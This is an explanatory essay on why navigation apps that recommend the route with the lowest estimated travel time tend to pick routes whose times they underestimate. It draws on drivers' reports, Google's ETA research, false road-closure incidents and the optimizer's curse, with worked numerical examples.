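# Adverse selection in algorithmic prediction: why acting on a navigation app's best estimate can mean acting on its errors

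## The problem, and the ideas needed to follow it

A navigation app such as Google Maps estimates how long each of many possible routes will take and recommends the one with the shortest estimate. A route can rank first because it is fast or because the app has underestimated its travel time, and the ranking doesn't show which. Drivers who always follow the recommendation therefore take underestimated routes disproportionately often. The same thing can happen wherever a person or a program picks an option by its estimated value. Some writers call this adverse selection, a term from the economics of insurance.

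### A commuter in Los Angeles

Mark Palko described the problem from his experience as a driver in *Waze Hallucinations* (2024), a post on the blog Observational Epidemiology. Some years earlier, he had been commuting from his home just off the 110 freeway in South Central Los Angeles to an office across from the Burbank Airport. The obvious route was the 110 to the 5, then the 5 to Burbank. His phone generally recommended that route when he got into the car, but occasionally, particularly around downtown, it redirected him off the freeway onto surface streets.

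A detour like that saves time only if the freeway has slowed a great deal. Palko could see no slowdown, and obeying would have meant forcing his way across traffic to the exit, so he started to ignore these suggestions. In nearly every case, he writes, the slowdown never appeared and his original arrival time was accurate. Sometimes traffic that had been moving well did seize up, and he thinks the residential streets would probably have been the better choice. He still checks the times before setting out and takes the route the algorithm picks. He distrusts only the last-minute changes, and only where he knows the streets.

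The type of mistake interested Palko. An app that lacks data, or that approximates to save computing time, should produce ordinary routes that are slightly worse than the best one. But these routes were convoluted and used streets with little or no live traffic data. He could explain them only by supposing that the algorithm had wrongly placed a major slowdown on a freeway.

Palko's evidence doesn't rule out another explanation. A claimed saving is the time an app says a route saves over the driver's usual route. It is the difference between two estimates, so an error in either one can create a saving that isn't there. The app may have overestimated the time on the freeway, as Palko supposes, or underestimated the time on the side streets, which is quite possible where there is little live data. To tell which, we would need the freeway time the phone showed when it suggested the route, and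 Palko doesn't give it. An outsider can't look up the answer either. Waze's *Routing server*, a page of community documentation, says that the company keeps the details of its routing algorithms private and that the page is based on observation, speculation and some information from staff.

The post also can't show that the detours were slower. Palko didn't drive them on the days he ignored them, and a side street might have got him there five minutes sooner even though he arrived at the time the phone first gave. He ignored suggestions when the road ahead looked clear, so his sample consists of suggestions he already had reason to doubt. Even if he had kept a tally, a high failure rate among those would be weak evidence about detours in general.

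Other drivers' reports are mixed. *Waze, inadvertently tested, won big last night*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, reports a success on a single night. Android Central's *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* reports that most of the people its writer asked no longer let Google Maps reroute them once they have left. The app-intelligence firm MWM recorded a fall in Waze's rating from 3.41 to 2.67 stars after an update of June 15, 2026. The main complaint was that the app now directed drivers off clear highways into residential streets, a change that Waze had not officially acknowledged. I would not put much weight on any of this, because ratings measure annoyance, and annoyed drivers have seldom timed the other route for comparison.

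### What the claim is

None of these complaints requires the apps to be bad at estimating, because estimates can be right on average over all routes without being right on average over the routes they cause us to take. Decision Science News (2010), in a post about a device that would give drivers feedback on its own advice, guessed that people who trust their GPS would be right much more often than wrong, and Palko's experience doesn't contradict that.

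Each route an app compares is called a candidate. The app's estimate for a candidate combines signal, which tracks the true travel time, and noise, which doesn't. If a route takes 30 minutes and the app shows 27, the estimate contains three minutes of noise, whatever the cause.

Most noise is small, but two sources of it need separate names. Stale data are readings that were right when the app took them but are now out of date, such as a jam recorded at 8:05 that had cleared by 8:15. A glitch is a rare, large error caused by a fault in the data or the map. PiunikaWeb's *Google Maps showing misleading times on alternate routes* relays reports from users who were 10 minutes from their destination when the app offered alternatives 20 to 30 minutes faster, which is impossible. The Forward's *Waze Spawns Massive Israel Traffic Jam After (False) Warning Of Closed Highway* describes a glitch that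 caused a traffic jam. During a morning rush hour, Waze wrongly showed Route 1, the main highway between Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, as closed. The company later attributed the mistake to human error.

A prior is what a person expects of an option before seeing its estimate. Palko had a fairly strong one, because he knew that the freeway ran almost straight to his office and that leaving it for surface streets seldom saves time unless the freeway is badly blocked. A visitor with a rental car has a much vaguer prior, and so has little basis for questioning the app's estimate.

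The last idea is conditional expectation, which is an average over the cases that meet some condition. For example, the average height of adults who play professional basketball differs from the average height of all adults. The distinction is easier to miss with travel times, because the driver never sees the full set of candidate routes.

Suppose an app recommends 100 detours because they look faster than the usual route. Of these, 80 are faster and 20 only look faster because of errors. To see how this affects the average, suppose also that the app assessed 1,000 detours in all and that its errors were perfectly balanced. These figures are invented, and they leave out the small errors that would affect every estimate.

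| Number of detours | Claimed saving | True saving | Does the app recommend them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes lost | Yes |
| 20 | 10 minutes lost | 5 minutes | No |
| 880 | None | None | No |

Twenty estimates are 15 minutes too favourable and twenty are 15 minutes too unfavourable, so the average error over the 1,000 detours is zero, and a statistician would call the estimates unbiased. But all the unfavourable errors are on detours that the app never recommends. On the 100 it recommends, drivers expect to save 5 minutes each but save an average of (80 × 5 − 20 × 10) / 100 = 2 minutes. In symbols, if *S* is the claimed saving, *T* the true one and *N* = *S* − *T* the noise, then E[*N*] = 0 while E[*N* | *S* > 0] = 3 minutes, where the bar means "given that".

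Following the app is still worthwhile in this example, since it saves an average of two minutes, though not five. That can change if the driver adds a condition of her own. Suppose she looks up the freeway before each exit and sees clear road in all 20 of the mistaken cases, but in only 10 of the 80 sound ones (the jam is there, but beyond the next hill). Of the 30 recommendations she receives with a clear road in view, only 10 are faster, and obeying all 30 lengthens her trip by an average of 5 minutes. In the other 70 cases, obeying saves her the full 5 minutes.

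This is why Palko and Decision Science News can both be right. Palko was describing the suggestions that arrived while the freeway looked clear, and Decision Science News was describing all of a device's advice. The same app can give good advice overall but bad advice when the freeway looks clear. Whether real apps do this depends on how often errors occur and how large they are, which we can't work out by arithmetic.

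A similar problem arises in science, where researchers customarily call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 5 percent, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong less than one time in twenty. The statistician Gelman (2014) argued that the share of significant results that are noise can be far higher than the one in twenty reported in a news article, and that the risk grows as the signal gets weaker and the measurements noisier. In the extreme case, if a laboratory tests 100 worthless drugs, about five will pass, and all five "discoveries" will be false. The 5 percent applies to all the tests of worthless drugs, but journal readers mostly see the results that passed.

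In the strict sense, adverse selection occurs when a better-informed party decides which deals happen, so the other party gets deals that are worse than average. In the broad sense, it is any process that leaves someone with options that are worse than estimated.

The navigation case fits the broad sense of adverse selection, most directly through the optimizer's curse, in which an option chosen for its high estimate turns out, on average, worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. One could dispute calling this adverse selection, since there is no seller.

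Butler's *The Surprising Persistence of Bad Signals* gives an example of how much can depend on the way options arrive. Several machines accept coins and try to reject counterfeits by size. One operator switches to a far better test, based on conductivity, and ends up with 12 counterfeits instead of the 10 it got with the old test. The new test accepts only 4 of the 20 counterfeits that come to this machine first. But customers whose coins fail the size test at other machines keep trying until they reach this one, and 8 more counterfeits get through. The better test therefore receives a worse mix of coins. An app's recommendations have also been filtered, but by the app's own ranking.

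### Two neighbouring problems

Drivers have other complaints about navigation apps that are easy to confuse with this one. The most common is crowding. KALW (2017) interviewed Rose-Margaret Itua, an engineering professor who used to let Google Maps direct her around a slow mile of Mission Boulevard on the way to Interstate 680. She stopped because so many other drivers were doing the same that the alternate route was jammed too. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, a simulation study, describes the general mechanism, in which recommendations that are each good for one person can interfere with one another when everyone follows them in the same space.

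With crowding, the app's estimate may have been correct at first, but drivers made it wrong by acting on it. Selection for errors can happen even if only one driver in the city has a navigation app. She would never encounter app-made crowding on a shortcut, but she would still follow the app down streets it had misjudged. The two problems can also occur together. When Waze wrongly marked Route 1 as closed, it sent so many drivers onto the alternative, Route 443, that they jammed it.

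The other complaint is that the app optimizes for a goal the driver doesn't share. Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* objects to a setting that prefers fuel-efficient routes, which by its account might add 10 minutes to a commute. Drivers can switch the setting off. Julia (2024), in *The Enshittification of Google Maps*, complains that the app keeps directing her off the West Side Highway in New York and through the loading zone of a ship terminal. She grants that this is probably faster, but she thinks it is antisocial, like driving on the shoulder, and doesn't want to do it. Perfect estimates would eliminate selection for errors, but they wouldn't resolve her complaint.

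Commercial motives also belong under this heading. Waze states that it labels paid content matching a search and puts it at the top of the search results. That policy concerns the places a driver looks up, and doesn't show that advertisers influence the choice of roads. One commenter under Palko's post wondered whether the app was diverting him onto quiet streets to collect data there. That would produce much the same detours as he saw, but it is only a guess, and he offers nothing that would test it.

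An experiment at Google shows that an app can deliberately depart from ranking routes purely for the individual driver, with little delay to that driver. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports that for six months, in 10 large US cities, Google Maps alternated between its normal routing and a version that steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. The modified version penalized those segments when ranking routes, so that a trip moved only if it had an alternative of similar travel time. It altered under 2 percent of observed trips. Median speeds rose by around 2 percent on the targeted segments and by around 0.35 percent across all the roads affected. The drivers whose routes changed were helping to relieve crowding, a goal that most of them had presumably not chosen. But "similar travel time" is itself an estimate, and an error in it could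 move a driver onto a slower road under either version of the routing.

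## How a navigation app estimates travel time, and where the errors enter

A navigation app can't measure a trip that hasn't happened yet, so it estimates the travel time from the times that other people's phones recorded on each short stretch of the route. Errors can enter at every stage. Some are only a few seconds and disappear within minutes, while others have stayed on the map for years.

Navigation companies publish little about how they estimate travel time. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Google was using at the time to predict estimated time of arrival (ETA), and reports tests on data from 2020 and January 2021. Google may have changed the system since. *Efficiency of ETA Prediction* (Yan, Johndrow and colleagues, 2024) gives a newer account of the methods in general use. For Waze, the only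 source is community documentation, which is partly speculative.

### From phones to speeds

Each phone running a navigation app leaves a trail of positions. As Yan and colleagues explain, a map-matching algorithm uses the trail to work out which roads the vehicle took and how long it spent on each segment. In Google's system, the segments average 50 to 100 metres.

Not all of these phones are in moving cars. According to Waze's documentation, people distort the recorded speeds by walking, cycling or sitting in their driveways with the app open. The size of the error depends on how many other phones are on the road. Suppose a car takes 45 seconds to cover 500 metres of street and a cyclist takes 120. If 49 cars and one cyclist pass along a busy avenue, the average is 46.5 seconds. If one car and one cyclist pass along a back street, the average is 82.5 seconds, nearly double the car's time.

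Phones can also report speeds that are too high. An older version of the Waze documentation describes a GPS fault that shows a car travelling at 1,000 mph. Its contributors see some evidence that Waze discards abnormal speeds, but warn that a wrong speed can persist for a very long time.

Map matching is most likely to fail where two roads run side by side. If a service road lies ten metres from a freeway, a small error in a phone's position can assign the car to the wrong road. Slow cars on the service road would then make the freeway look jammed, and fast cars on the freeway would make the service road look clear. Either mistake would make the app more likely to route drivers off the freeway. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, but the errors would probably recur in the same places because the layout of the roads doesn't change.

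Junctions cause a subtler error. Drivers going straight on may be moving freely while drivers on the same stretch of road queue for an exit. Google and Waze both deal with this by recording separate times for each direction a driver can take at the end of a segment. According to Waze's documentation, this can fail when the queue for an exit reaches back into an earlier segment that has only one way out. The app can no longer separate the two groups there, so it records one average speed for everybody. The through traffic then appears to slow down when it hasn't, and Waze may reroute drivers unnecessarily.

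Suppose that 30 cars drive straight through 500 metres of freeway in 20 seconds each, while 10 cars queue for five minutes on the same stretch to reach the exit. The average is (30 × 20 + 10 × 300) / 40 = 90 seconds, so an app that used this average would overestimate the time for cars going straight by 70 seconds. Three such exits in a row would add three and a half minutes to the estimate. This could explain the slowdowns that Palko never found, since he noticed the detours mostly around downtown Los Angeles, where interchanges are close together.

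### From speeds to a travel time

Once the app has times for individual segments, it must weigh current traffic against usual traffic. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues gave their model both kinds of data. The live data are average speeds in each of the previous 17 two-minute windows, so they go back 34 minutes. The historical data are speeds for the same time of day and day of the week, averaged over the past 17 weeks.

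Live readings are always slightly old. Google's servers store predictions and refresh them periodically, and the researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy when they refreshed them as rarely as every two minutes. That result is an average, and traffic changes little most of the time, so it doesn't rule out large errors in the few minutes after a crash clears. On a quiet street, the latest reading may be half an hour old because no phone has passed since.

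When there are no recent readings, the app uses historical speeds. Waze's documentation describes grouping these into time slots as short as 30 minutes for roads with plenty of data and up to a full day for roads with little. In its example, traffic on a road moves at 12 mph at 5 p.m. and 60 mph at 10 a.m. If drivers have recorded 1,000 speeds around 5 p.m. and only two at 10 a.m., the morning estimate will still be close to 12 mph. Over five miles, a 5-minute drive then appears to take 25 minutes, and the app won't recommend the road even though it is clear.

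The same mistake can also make a street look faster than it is, which attracts drivers. If people have mostly used a side street in the middle of the day, its all-day average will make it look too fast at 5 p.m., when an app is searching for ways around the freeway.

Historical averages also respond slowly to change. Suppose roadworks began two weeks ago and doubled the time on a stretch from 5 minutes to 10. An average that weights each of the past 17 weeks equally is (15 × 5 + 2 × 10) / 17, or about 5.6 minutes. After the work ends, the average stays too high for up to 17 weeks. Live readings can correct these errors on a busy road, but they help less on a road with few phones.

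On a longer trip, a driver who leaves at 5:00 might reach the last stretch at 5:40, so the app also has to predict how fast traffic will be moving there at that time. Google joined segments into groups of about 20, called supersegments, and predicted the travel time over each group for a car entering it now, and in 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. The app uses the predicted time for the first group to estimate when the car will reach the second, then interpolates between the second group's two forecasts nearest that time. It repeats this for each group to the end of the route.

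Derrow-Pinion and colleagues compared their model with simpler estimates that used only live speeds or only historical ones. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in seconds, over a single supersegment, which in Los Angeles was about 1.8 kilometres long. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

| City | Live speeds: now | Live speeds: in an hour | Historical speeds: now | Historical speeds: in an hour | Google's model: now | Google's model: in an hour |
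|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 42 | 70 | 48 | 52 | 37 | 47 |
| Los Angeles | 48 | 79 | 53 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Tokyo | 64 | 81 | 64 | 68 | 52 | 60 |
| Singapore | 45 | 76 | 58 | 61 | 37 | 51 |

Live speeds gave better estimates than historical speeds in every city for a car entering the stretch now, though only barely in Tokyo, and worse estimates in every city for a car entering in an hour. A jam at the far end of a long route is therefore weak evidence that there will be a jam when the driver gets there, and an app that calculated routes as if the jam would still be there would recommend too many detours. Google's model did better than either method alone because it could combine the two. According to its documentation, Waze uses live speeds when it can, but can't use them far into the future, so its initial estimate for a trip of about half an hour or more is partly based on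 historical speeds.

The app then adds up the estimates for each segment. *DuETA* (2022), which describes the system at the Chinese service Baidu Maps, reports that a route usually has hundreds of consecutive segments. The error in the total depends on whether the segment errors are related. Suppose a route has 200 segments and the typical error on each is 3 seconds. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical error for the whole route is 3 × √200, or about 42 seconds. If they are all in the same direction, the total error is 600 seconds, or 10 minutes.

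Errors in the same direction on both routes matter less when choosing between them. Unexpected rain slows both the freeway and the side streets, so the app may still rank the routes correctly even though its arrival time will be wrong. Errors are more troublesome when a single cause affects several segments of only one route, such as when the speeds for a chain of side streets all come from quieter hours.

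Engineers disagree about how finely to divide the road. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues predicted times for whole supersegments, partly because they expected errors to accumulate when they summed individual segments. Yan and colleagues argue against going further and predicting the whole trip at once. In their mathematical model, if a delay on one segment never makes a delay on another less likely, the best segment-based method always has a lower mean squared error than a wide range of whole-trip methods. Segment-based methods have an advantage mainly because many more cars have crossed any one segment than have driven the exact same route, which gives them more data. The model simplifies traffic, but the result explains why apps still add up times for small pieces of road even though errors can accumulate.

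Finally, the app has to decide which routes to compare. In Google's system, a separate program proposed the routes before the model estimated their times. Waze can't examine every possible route over a long distance, so its search ignores minor roads in the middle of long trips. This can cause it to miss the best route, but it doesn't create a false time saving. Palko expected this type of mistake from an app that takes computational shortcuts. According to the older Waze documentation, Waze added five seconds for every junction on a newly mapped road until cars had driven over it, which works against detours onto new roads.

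### How large the ordinary errors are

Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also measured the errors of Google's model over whole trips during one week of January 2021. The root-mean-square error was 109 seconds in Singapore, 119 in New York, 138 in Los Angeles and 182 in Tokyo, so a typical estimate was wrong by about two or three minutes.

No app could eliminate all of this error. Yan and colleagues divide the squared error into two parts. One is the gap between the app's estimate and the average time for such a trip, which better data can reduce. The other is the variation of individual trips around that average. If two cars leave a minute apart and only one hits a red light, no estimate made in advance can be exactly right for both.

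If the travel-time estimates for two routes each have a typical error of 138 seconds, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between them is √2 × 138, or about 195 seconds. A predicted saving of three minutes from taking a detour would then be smaller than the typical error in that prediction.

This calculation could be too pessimistic, because two routes between the same places often share some roads, and errors on the shared part cancel. It could also be too optimistic, because a detour often uses roads for which the app has less data. Google had about a million supersegments, which covered most freeways and major arterials and some popular shortcuts. Less busy surface streets got simpler models that treated each segment separately. When an app compares a freeway with a chain of residential streets, its estimate for the freeway is based on a great deal of data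 and its estimate for the streets on very little.

The accuracy figures also cover only trips that people made, because the error on a route can't be measured unless someone drives it. The average error can therefore be low even if the errors are large on streets that drivers rarely use, and some of those streets will be among the app's candidate routes the next time the freeway slows.

### Why a closed road can look fast

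An app can detect a jam from slow speed readings, but a closed road produces no readings. If the app falls back on the usual speed when readings are missing, it will estimate the same travel time for the closed road as on a normal day. The closed road may even appear to be the better route, because diverted traffic has slowed the neighbouring roads.

The published descriptions make this plausible. Waze uses live speeds where recent drivers have supplied them and historical speeds elsewhere, and Derrow-Pinion and colleagues mention fallback models for segments without live data. Neither description covers how these fallbacks handle closed roads. The direct testimony comes from a letter to the magazine Radio World by Laetz, who owned a radio station in Malibu and had been doing live traffic reports for the Santa Monica Mountains for nine years. He complained that Waze and similar apps treat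 the lack of traffic on a closed road as "smooth sailing", sometimes for hours or even days. He was defending human traffic reporters against their automated competition and gave no measurements, but he had closure information from the sheriff and fire department, so he was better placed than most drivers to notice such errors.

In principle, an algorithm could treat an absence of phones on a road as a sign that the road may be closed. How well that works depends on how many app users normally drive there. If six pass per minute on average, arriving at random, the chance of seeing none for ten minutes is e^−60, which is effectively zero, so a freeway with no phones for that long is almost certainly closed. If one passes every 20 minutes on average, the chance of seeing none is 61 percent over ten minutes (e^−0.5) and 5 percent over an hour. A quiet mountain road or residential street can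 therefore be closed for a long time before the absence of phones is strong evidence of the closure.

Sometimes the error comes from the map itself and doesn't depend on live data. WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’* reports on residents of Wingate, North Carolina, who asked Google to stop sending drivers down two private roads. One was a dead end where an ambulance repeatedly got stuck while trying to reach a patient. The station's reporter confirmed that Google directed drivers onto both roads.

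### Which errors produce a detour

An error in either estimate can create a false time saving, so the table groups errors by whether they make a road look faster or slower than it is. The error sizes are rough, and several come from the invented examples above.

| Error | How the road looks | Size | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jam has cleared but the readings are old | Too slow | Minutes | Minutes on a busy road |
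| An exit queue is mixed with through traffic | Too slow | About a minute per exit | As long as the queue |
| A phone belongs to a cyclist or is in a parked car | Too slow | Seconds, or more on a quiet street | Until enough cars pass |
| A false closure | Impassable | The whole road | Hours or days |
| A jam has formed but no phone has reported it | Too fast | Minutes | Longer on quiet streets |
| The historical speeds come from quieter hours | Too fast | Minutes | Until more people drive there at busy times |
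| An unrecorded closure | Too fast | Unlimited | Hours or days |
| A road on the map that cars can't or may not use | Too fast | Unlimited | Sometimes years |

Each of these errors can occur on either road. An outdated report of a jam on the freeway sends the driver on a needless detour, while one on the side street keeps the driver from taking a detour that would have saved time.

The usual road is less exposed to these errors than the alternative. It is often a freeway with many phones on it, so old readings and stray cyclists should have little effect on its estimate. The alternative has less data, so small errors that make a road look too fast are more likely there. This counts somewhat against Palko's explanation that the app wrongly detected a slowdown on the freeway, though a queue at an exit mistaken for freeway traffic, or a false closure, could still cause that error.

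The estimate for the alternative route may sometimes be wrong. Waze's documentation includes an observation by contributors that the app has sent drivers through side streets to avoid traffic lights, and then gone back to recommending the road with the lights once it had collected more accurate speed data from the side streets. This is what we would see if the app had at first underestimated the travel time on the side streets. There is no count of how often this happens.

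### False closures

A single mistaken closure entry removes a road from consideration, because closures don't go through the averaging that dilutes a bad speed reading. Every driver who would have used the road gets a detour.

On a Wednesday morning in 2017, a Waze employee wrongly marked Route 1 in Israel as closed. According to The Times of Israel, the app diverted hundreds of drivers. Waze apologized and said it had fixed the mistake as soon as someone reported it.

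A much larger failure occurred in Germany on May 29, 2025, Ascension Day, a public holiday with heavy traffic. Google Maps wrongly marked motorways across the country as closed. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany* (2025) describes people looking for other routes and causing jams nationwide, while others called the police to ask about the supposed standstill. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that some drivers had already turned onto narrow country roads before they realized the motorways were open. Apple Maps and Waze showed normal conditions throughout.

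The false closures disappeared after a few hours. Google said it was investigating, and Engadget described the cause as unclear. According to a Belgian news report cited by Brussels Signal, Google Maps gets its traffic information from outside data providers, public transport authorities and users. The fault could therefore have originated outside the company or in the software that combines these sources.

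Two incidents in 2026 lasted longer. On March 10, Google Maps showed the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day, according to the city's press release *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Many drivers left the motorway and added to the city's rush-hour traffic. Andreas Kowol, the city's head of transport, said Google should correct such errors within minutes. The police told callers that the motorway had been open the whole time, as N1's *Jedna greška na prometnoj aplikaciji napravila kaos* reports, and Google again promised to look into the cause.

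If phones were still moving along the A3 at normal speeds, the app was receiving evidence that the closure was false. It evidently gave the closure priority over that evidence. That may be a reasonable rule when there are only a few phones on a closed road, since they could belong to construction workers or police officers, but it's hard to defend for a motorway full of traffic.

The other incident happened in Scotland over a weekend in September, when Google Maps wrongly marked the A9, a main road, as closed and sent its traffic along a single-track country road in Perthshire. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that residents of three villages could not leave their homes. According to *Navigacija jih je zavedla*, a Slovenian news report, one resident, Joanne Boyne, told the BBC that a drive of just under five kilometres had taken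 her 45 minutes instead of the usual 10. Cars, motorhomes and lorries had to reverse or pull into fields to get past each other. The detour was probably slower for drivers than the A9 would have been even at its worst.

A false closure can also start from real roadworks. The Italian news agency 9colonne reported that Google Maps told drivers to leave the Brenner motorway between Bolzano and Trento when resurfacing work had only narrowed the carriageway. A person or a program may have turned a roadworks notice into a closure notice, but nobody has confirmed that.

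In other cases, the information was correct at first but stayed up too long. Laetz complained that closure marks on Waze often remained for 12 to 24 hours after a road had reopened. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a similar problem on Google Maps in October 2026. Drivers can report a crash or an object on the road, and the app asks other users whether it is still there. A report normally expires if nobody confirms it, but a glitch was keeping reports up for hours or days, apparently in certain areas such as Chicago.

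According to Waze's documentation, manual reports of jams and accidents appear on the map but don't affect routing. Only closures and speeds the app detects automatically do.

This also limits what a person can achieve by lying. Someone who wants to keep traffic off her street can report an imaginary jam there, but on Waze that should only change what other drivers see, not their routes. To make the street look slow so that the app sends fewer cars down it, she would need phones that appear to crawl along it, as happens by accident when people sit in their driveways with the app open. A few phones might be enough if hardly anyone else drives there. To create a false detour, she would have to do the same on the main road, where real drivers would heavily outnumber her phones, or get a false closure onto the map. Google may be more vulnerable than Waze to false closures if it gives weight to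 user reports.

News reports can't show how common false closures are, because newspapers cover a false closure on a motorway for the damage it causes but would never report one on an empty lane.

### The collapsed bridge in Hickory

The opposite error had the worst consequence. On September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from a birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge into Snow Creek and he drowned (Schoenbaum, 2023). His family says he was following directions from Google Maps.

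The bridge had fallen in 2013. According to the family's lawsuit, several people had told Google about it. Schoenbaum writes that one Hickory resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020, and Google confirmed by email that November that it was reviewing her report. The family claims that Google did nothing further.

Other safeguards had failed. Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions* reports that, according to the State Highway Patrol, barriers at the bridge were missing after vandalism. Not all maps had the error, though. WCNC, a local television station, published a screenshot in which MapQuest showed a break in the road where Google Maps didn't.

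The estimate would not have made a driver suspicious, because the route over the bridge looked like an ordinary way home and the predicted saving was not extraordinary. No car could have crossed in nine years, so there were no slow readings to raise the estimated time. The map included the bridge, and a typical speed for a small road was enough to produce a believable travel time.

Paxson's widow, Alicia, sued Google and the private owners of the bridge for negligence on September 19, 2023. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement by her law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, identifies the case as *A. Paxson v. Google, LLC, Tarde, LLC, et al.*, in the Superior Court of Wake County. Google Maps kept directing drivers over the bridge until the Thursday after the filing, according to a report by the news site SFGATE that Hiru News republished. Google expressed sympathy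 to the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. None of these reports mentions a ruling or a settlement, so the claim that Google ignored the warnings remains an allegation.

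## Why choosing the best estimate favours errors

A navigation app recommends the route with the lowest estimated travel time, so the routes it recommends take longer on average than it predicts, even if its estimates for all routes are right on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. A company might pay $50,000 for a study that estimates the value of several projects, when a complete analysis would cost millions, and then choose the project with the highest estimate. In 1984 Harrison and March had written about "postdecision surprise", the difference between a chosen option's actual value and the value the analysis predicted. Smith and Winkler showed that if a manager always picks the highest estimate, this surprise will be negative on average.

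People had encountered special cases much earlier. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding from a petroleum journal and a 1974 note on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. Economists call the auction version the winner's curse.

### The proof

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for options where a higher value is better. The signs are reversed here because lower travel times are better.

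Let *T* be a route's true time and *E* the app's estimate of it. Call the route with the lowest estimate *c*, for chosen, and the route that is truly fastest *b*, for best. Two things must be true:

- *E*(*c*) ≤ *E*(*b*), because the app chose the lowest estimate.
- *T*(*c*) ≥ *T*(*b*), because no route is faster than the fastest one.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

*T*(*c*) − *E*(*c*) ≥ *T*(*b*) − *E*(*b*).

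The left side is how much longer the chosen route takes than the app shows, and the right side is the same difference for the fastest route. Which route is fastest depends only on the roads, not on the app's errors, so the right side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The left side must then average zero or more.

We can't assume that the left side also averages zero, because the app's errors affect which route is *c*. Route *c* may be the freeway on Monday and a side street on Tuesday, and it tends to be a route whose travel time the app has underestimated that day.

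The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or be independent, and the estimates can be more accurate for some routes than for others. The average is zero only if the fastest route always has the lowest estimate. If several routes tie for fastest, their estimates must always tie too.

### Ten identical routes

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a set of routes all take 30 minutes, and that the app's errors are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. About two-thirds of the estimates then fall between 26 and 34 minutes.

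Any one estimate has a 16 percent chance of being below 26 minutes. The chance that at least one is that low rises to 40 percent with three estimates and 82 percent with ten, so the lowest estimate tends to fall as the app compares more routes. Smith and Winkler calculated the average gap for up to ten options. The figure for 30 options comes from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

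| Routes compared | Average gap, in standard deviations | Average lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 minutes |
| 2 | 0.56 | 27.7 minutes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 26.6 minutes |
| 4 | 1.03 | 25.9 minutes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23.8 minutes |
| 30 | About 2 | About 22 minutes |

The second route lowers the average by 2.3 minutes, but the tenth lowers it by only 0.2.

If a driver's usual route is one of the ten, the app recommends a different one on nine days out of ten, and on those days it shows an average saving of 6.8 minutes. She saves no time by switching, because all ten routes take equally long.

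The 4-minute error is an invented figure. Google's model had a typical error of 138 seconds over whole trips in Los Angeles, and with errors of that size the lowest of ten estimates would be about three and a half minutes too low. This is probably an overestimate, because part of the 138 seconds comes from chance events on the road after the app has chosen a route, which can't affect the ranking.

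### Routes that differ

Smith and Winkler call identical options the worst case, in a sense, because even perfect estimates of them would be the same. When the true times differ, errors determine the ranking less often.

Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The figures they first published for the average disappointment were too low, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced them with larger ones. The table converts some of the corrected figures into minutes, again with errors of 4 minutes. A gap of 4 minutes, for example, means that the three routes take 30, 34 and 38 minutes.

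| Gap between routes | Chance of picking the fastest | Average underestimate of the chosen route | Part due to picking a slower route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All equally fast | 3.4 minutes | None |
| 1.6 minutes | 50% | 3.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 73% | 2.2 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 92% | 0.8 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

The last column needs some explanation. A trip can take longer than estimated because the lowest estimate was below even the fastest route's true time, or because the driver took a slower route. The original figures include only the first effect, so subtracting them from the corrected ones gives the time lost on slower routes. That loss is largest when the difference between the routes' true times is about as large as the errors. If the routes take equally long, the driver loses no time by taking either one, and if their times are far apart, the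 app seldom picks the slower one.

### Routes that share roads

So far the errors have been independent, but routes that share roads also share errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with an example, adapted here to driving. Two routes both take 30 minutes, and the app estimates each at either 26 or 34 minutes with equal probability.

If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is 26 minutes, and the app then shows 26. Otherwise it shows 34. The average is 28, which is 2 minutes below the true time of 30. If both routes always have the same error, the app shows 26 half the time and 34 half the time, so its average is correct. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is 26 every day, so the time shown is always 4 minutes too low.

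In most real cases, the routes' errors are partly shared. If half of the variance (the squared standard deviation) comes from shared roads, only the other half can affect the ranking, and the curse shrinks to √½, or about 0.71, of its size with independent errors. The lowest of three estimates then averages 27.6 minutes instead of 26.6, and the lowest of ten averages 25.6 instead of 23.8. Five variants of the same freeway route therefore add much less to the curse than five separate routes would.

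A road network contains a huge number of routes. *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce* (2026) describes the most straightforward way to choose among them, which is to treat the estimate for each piece of road as correct and run a standard shortest-path algorithm. At every junction, the algorithm can choose a road because an error makes it look better than it is.

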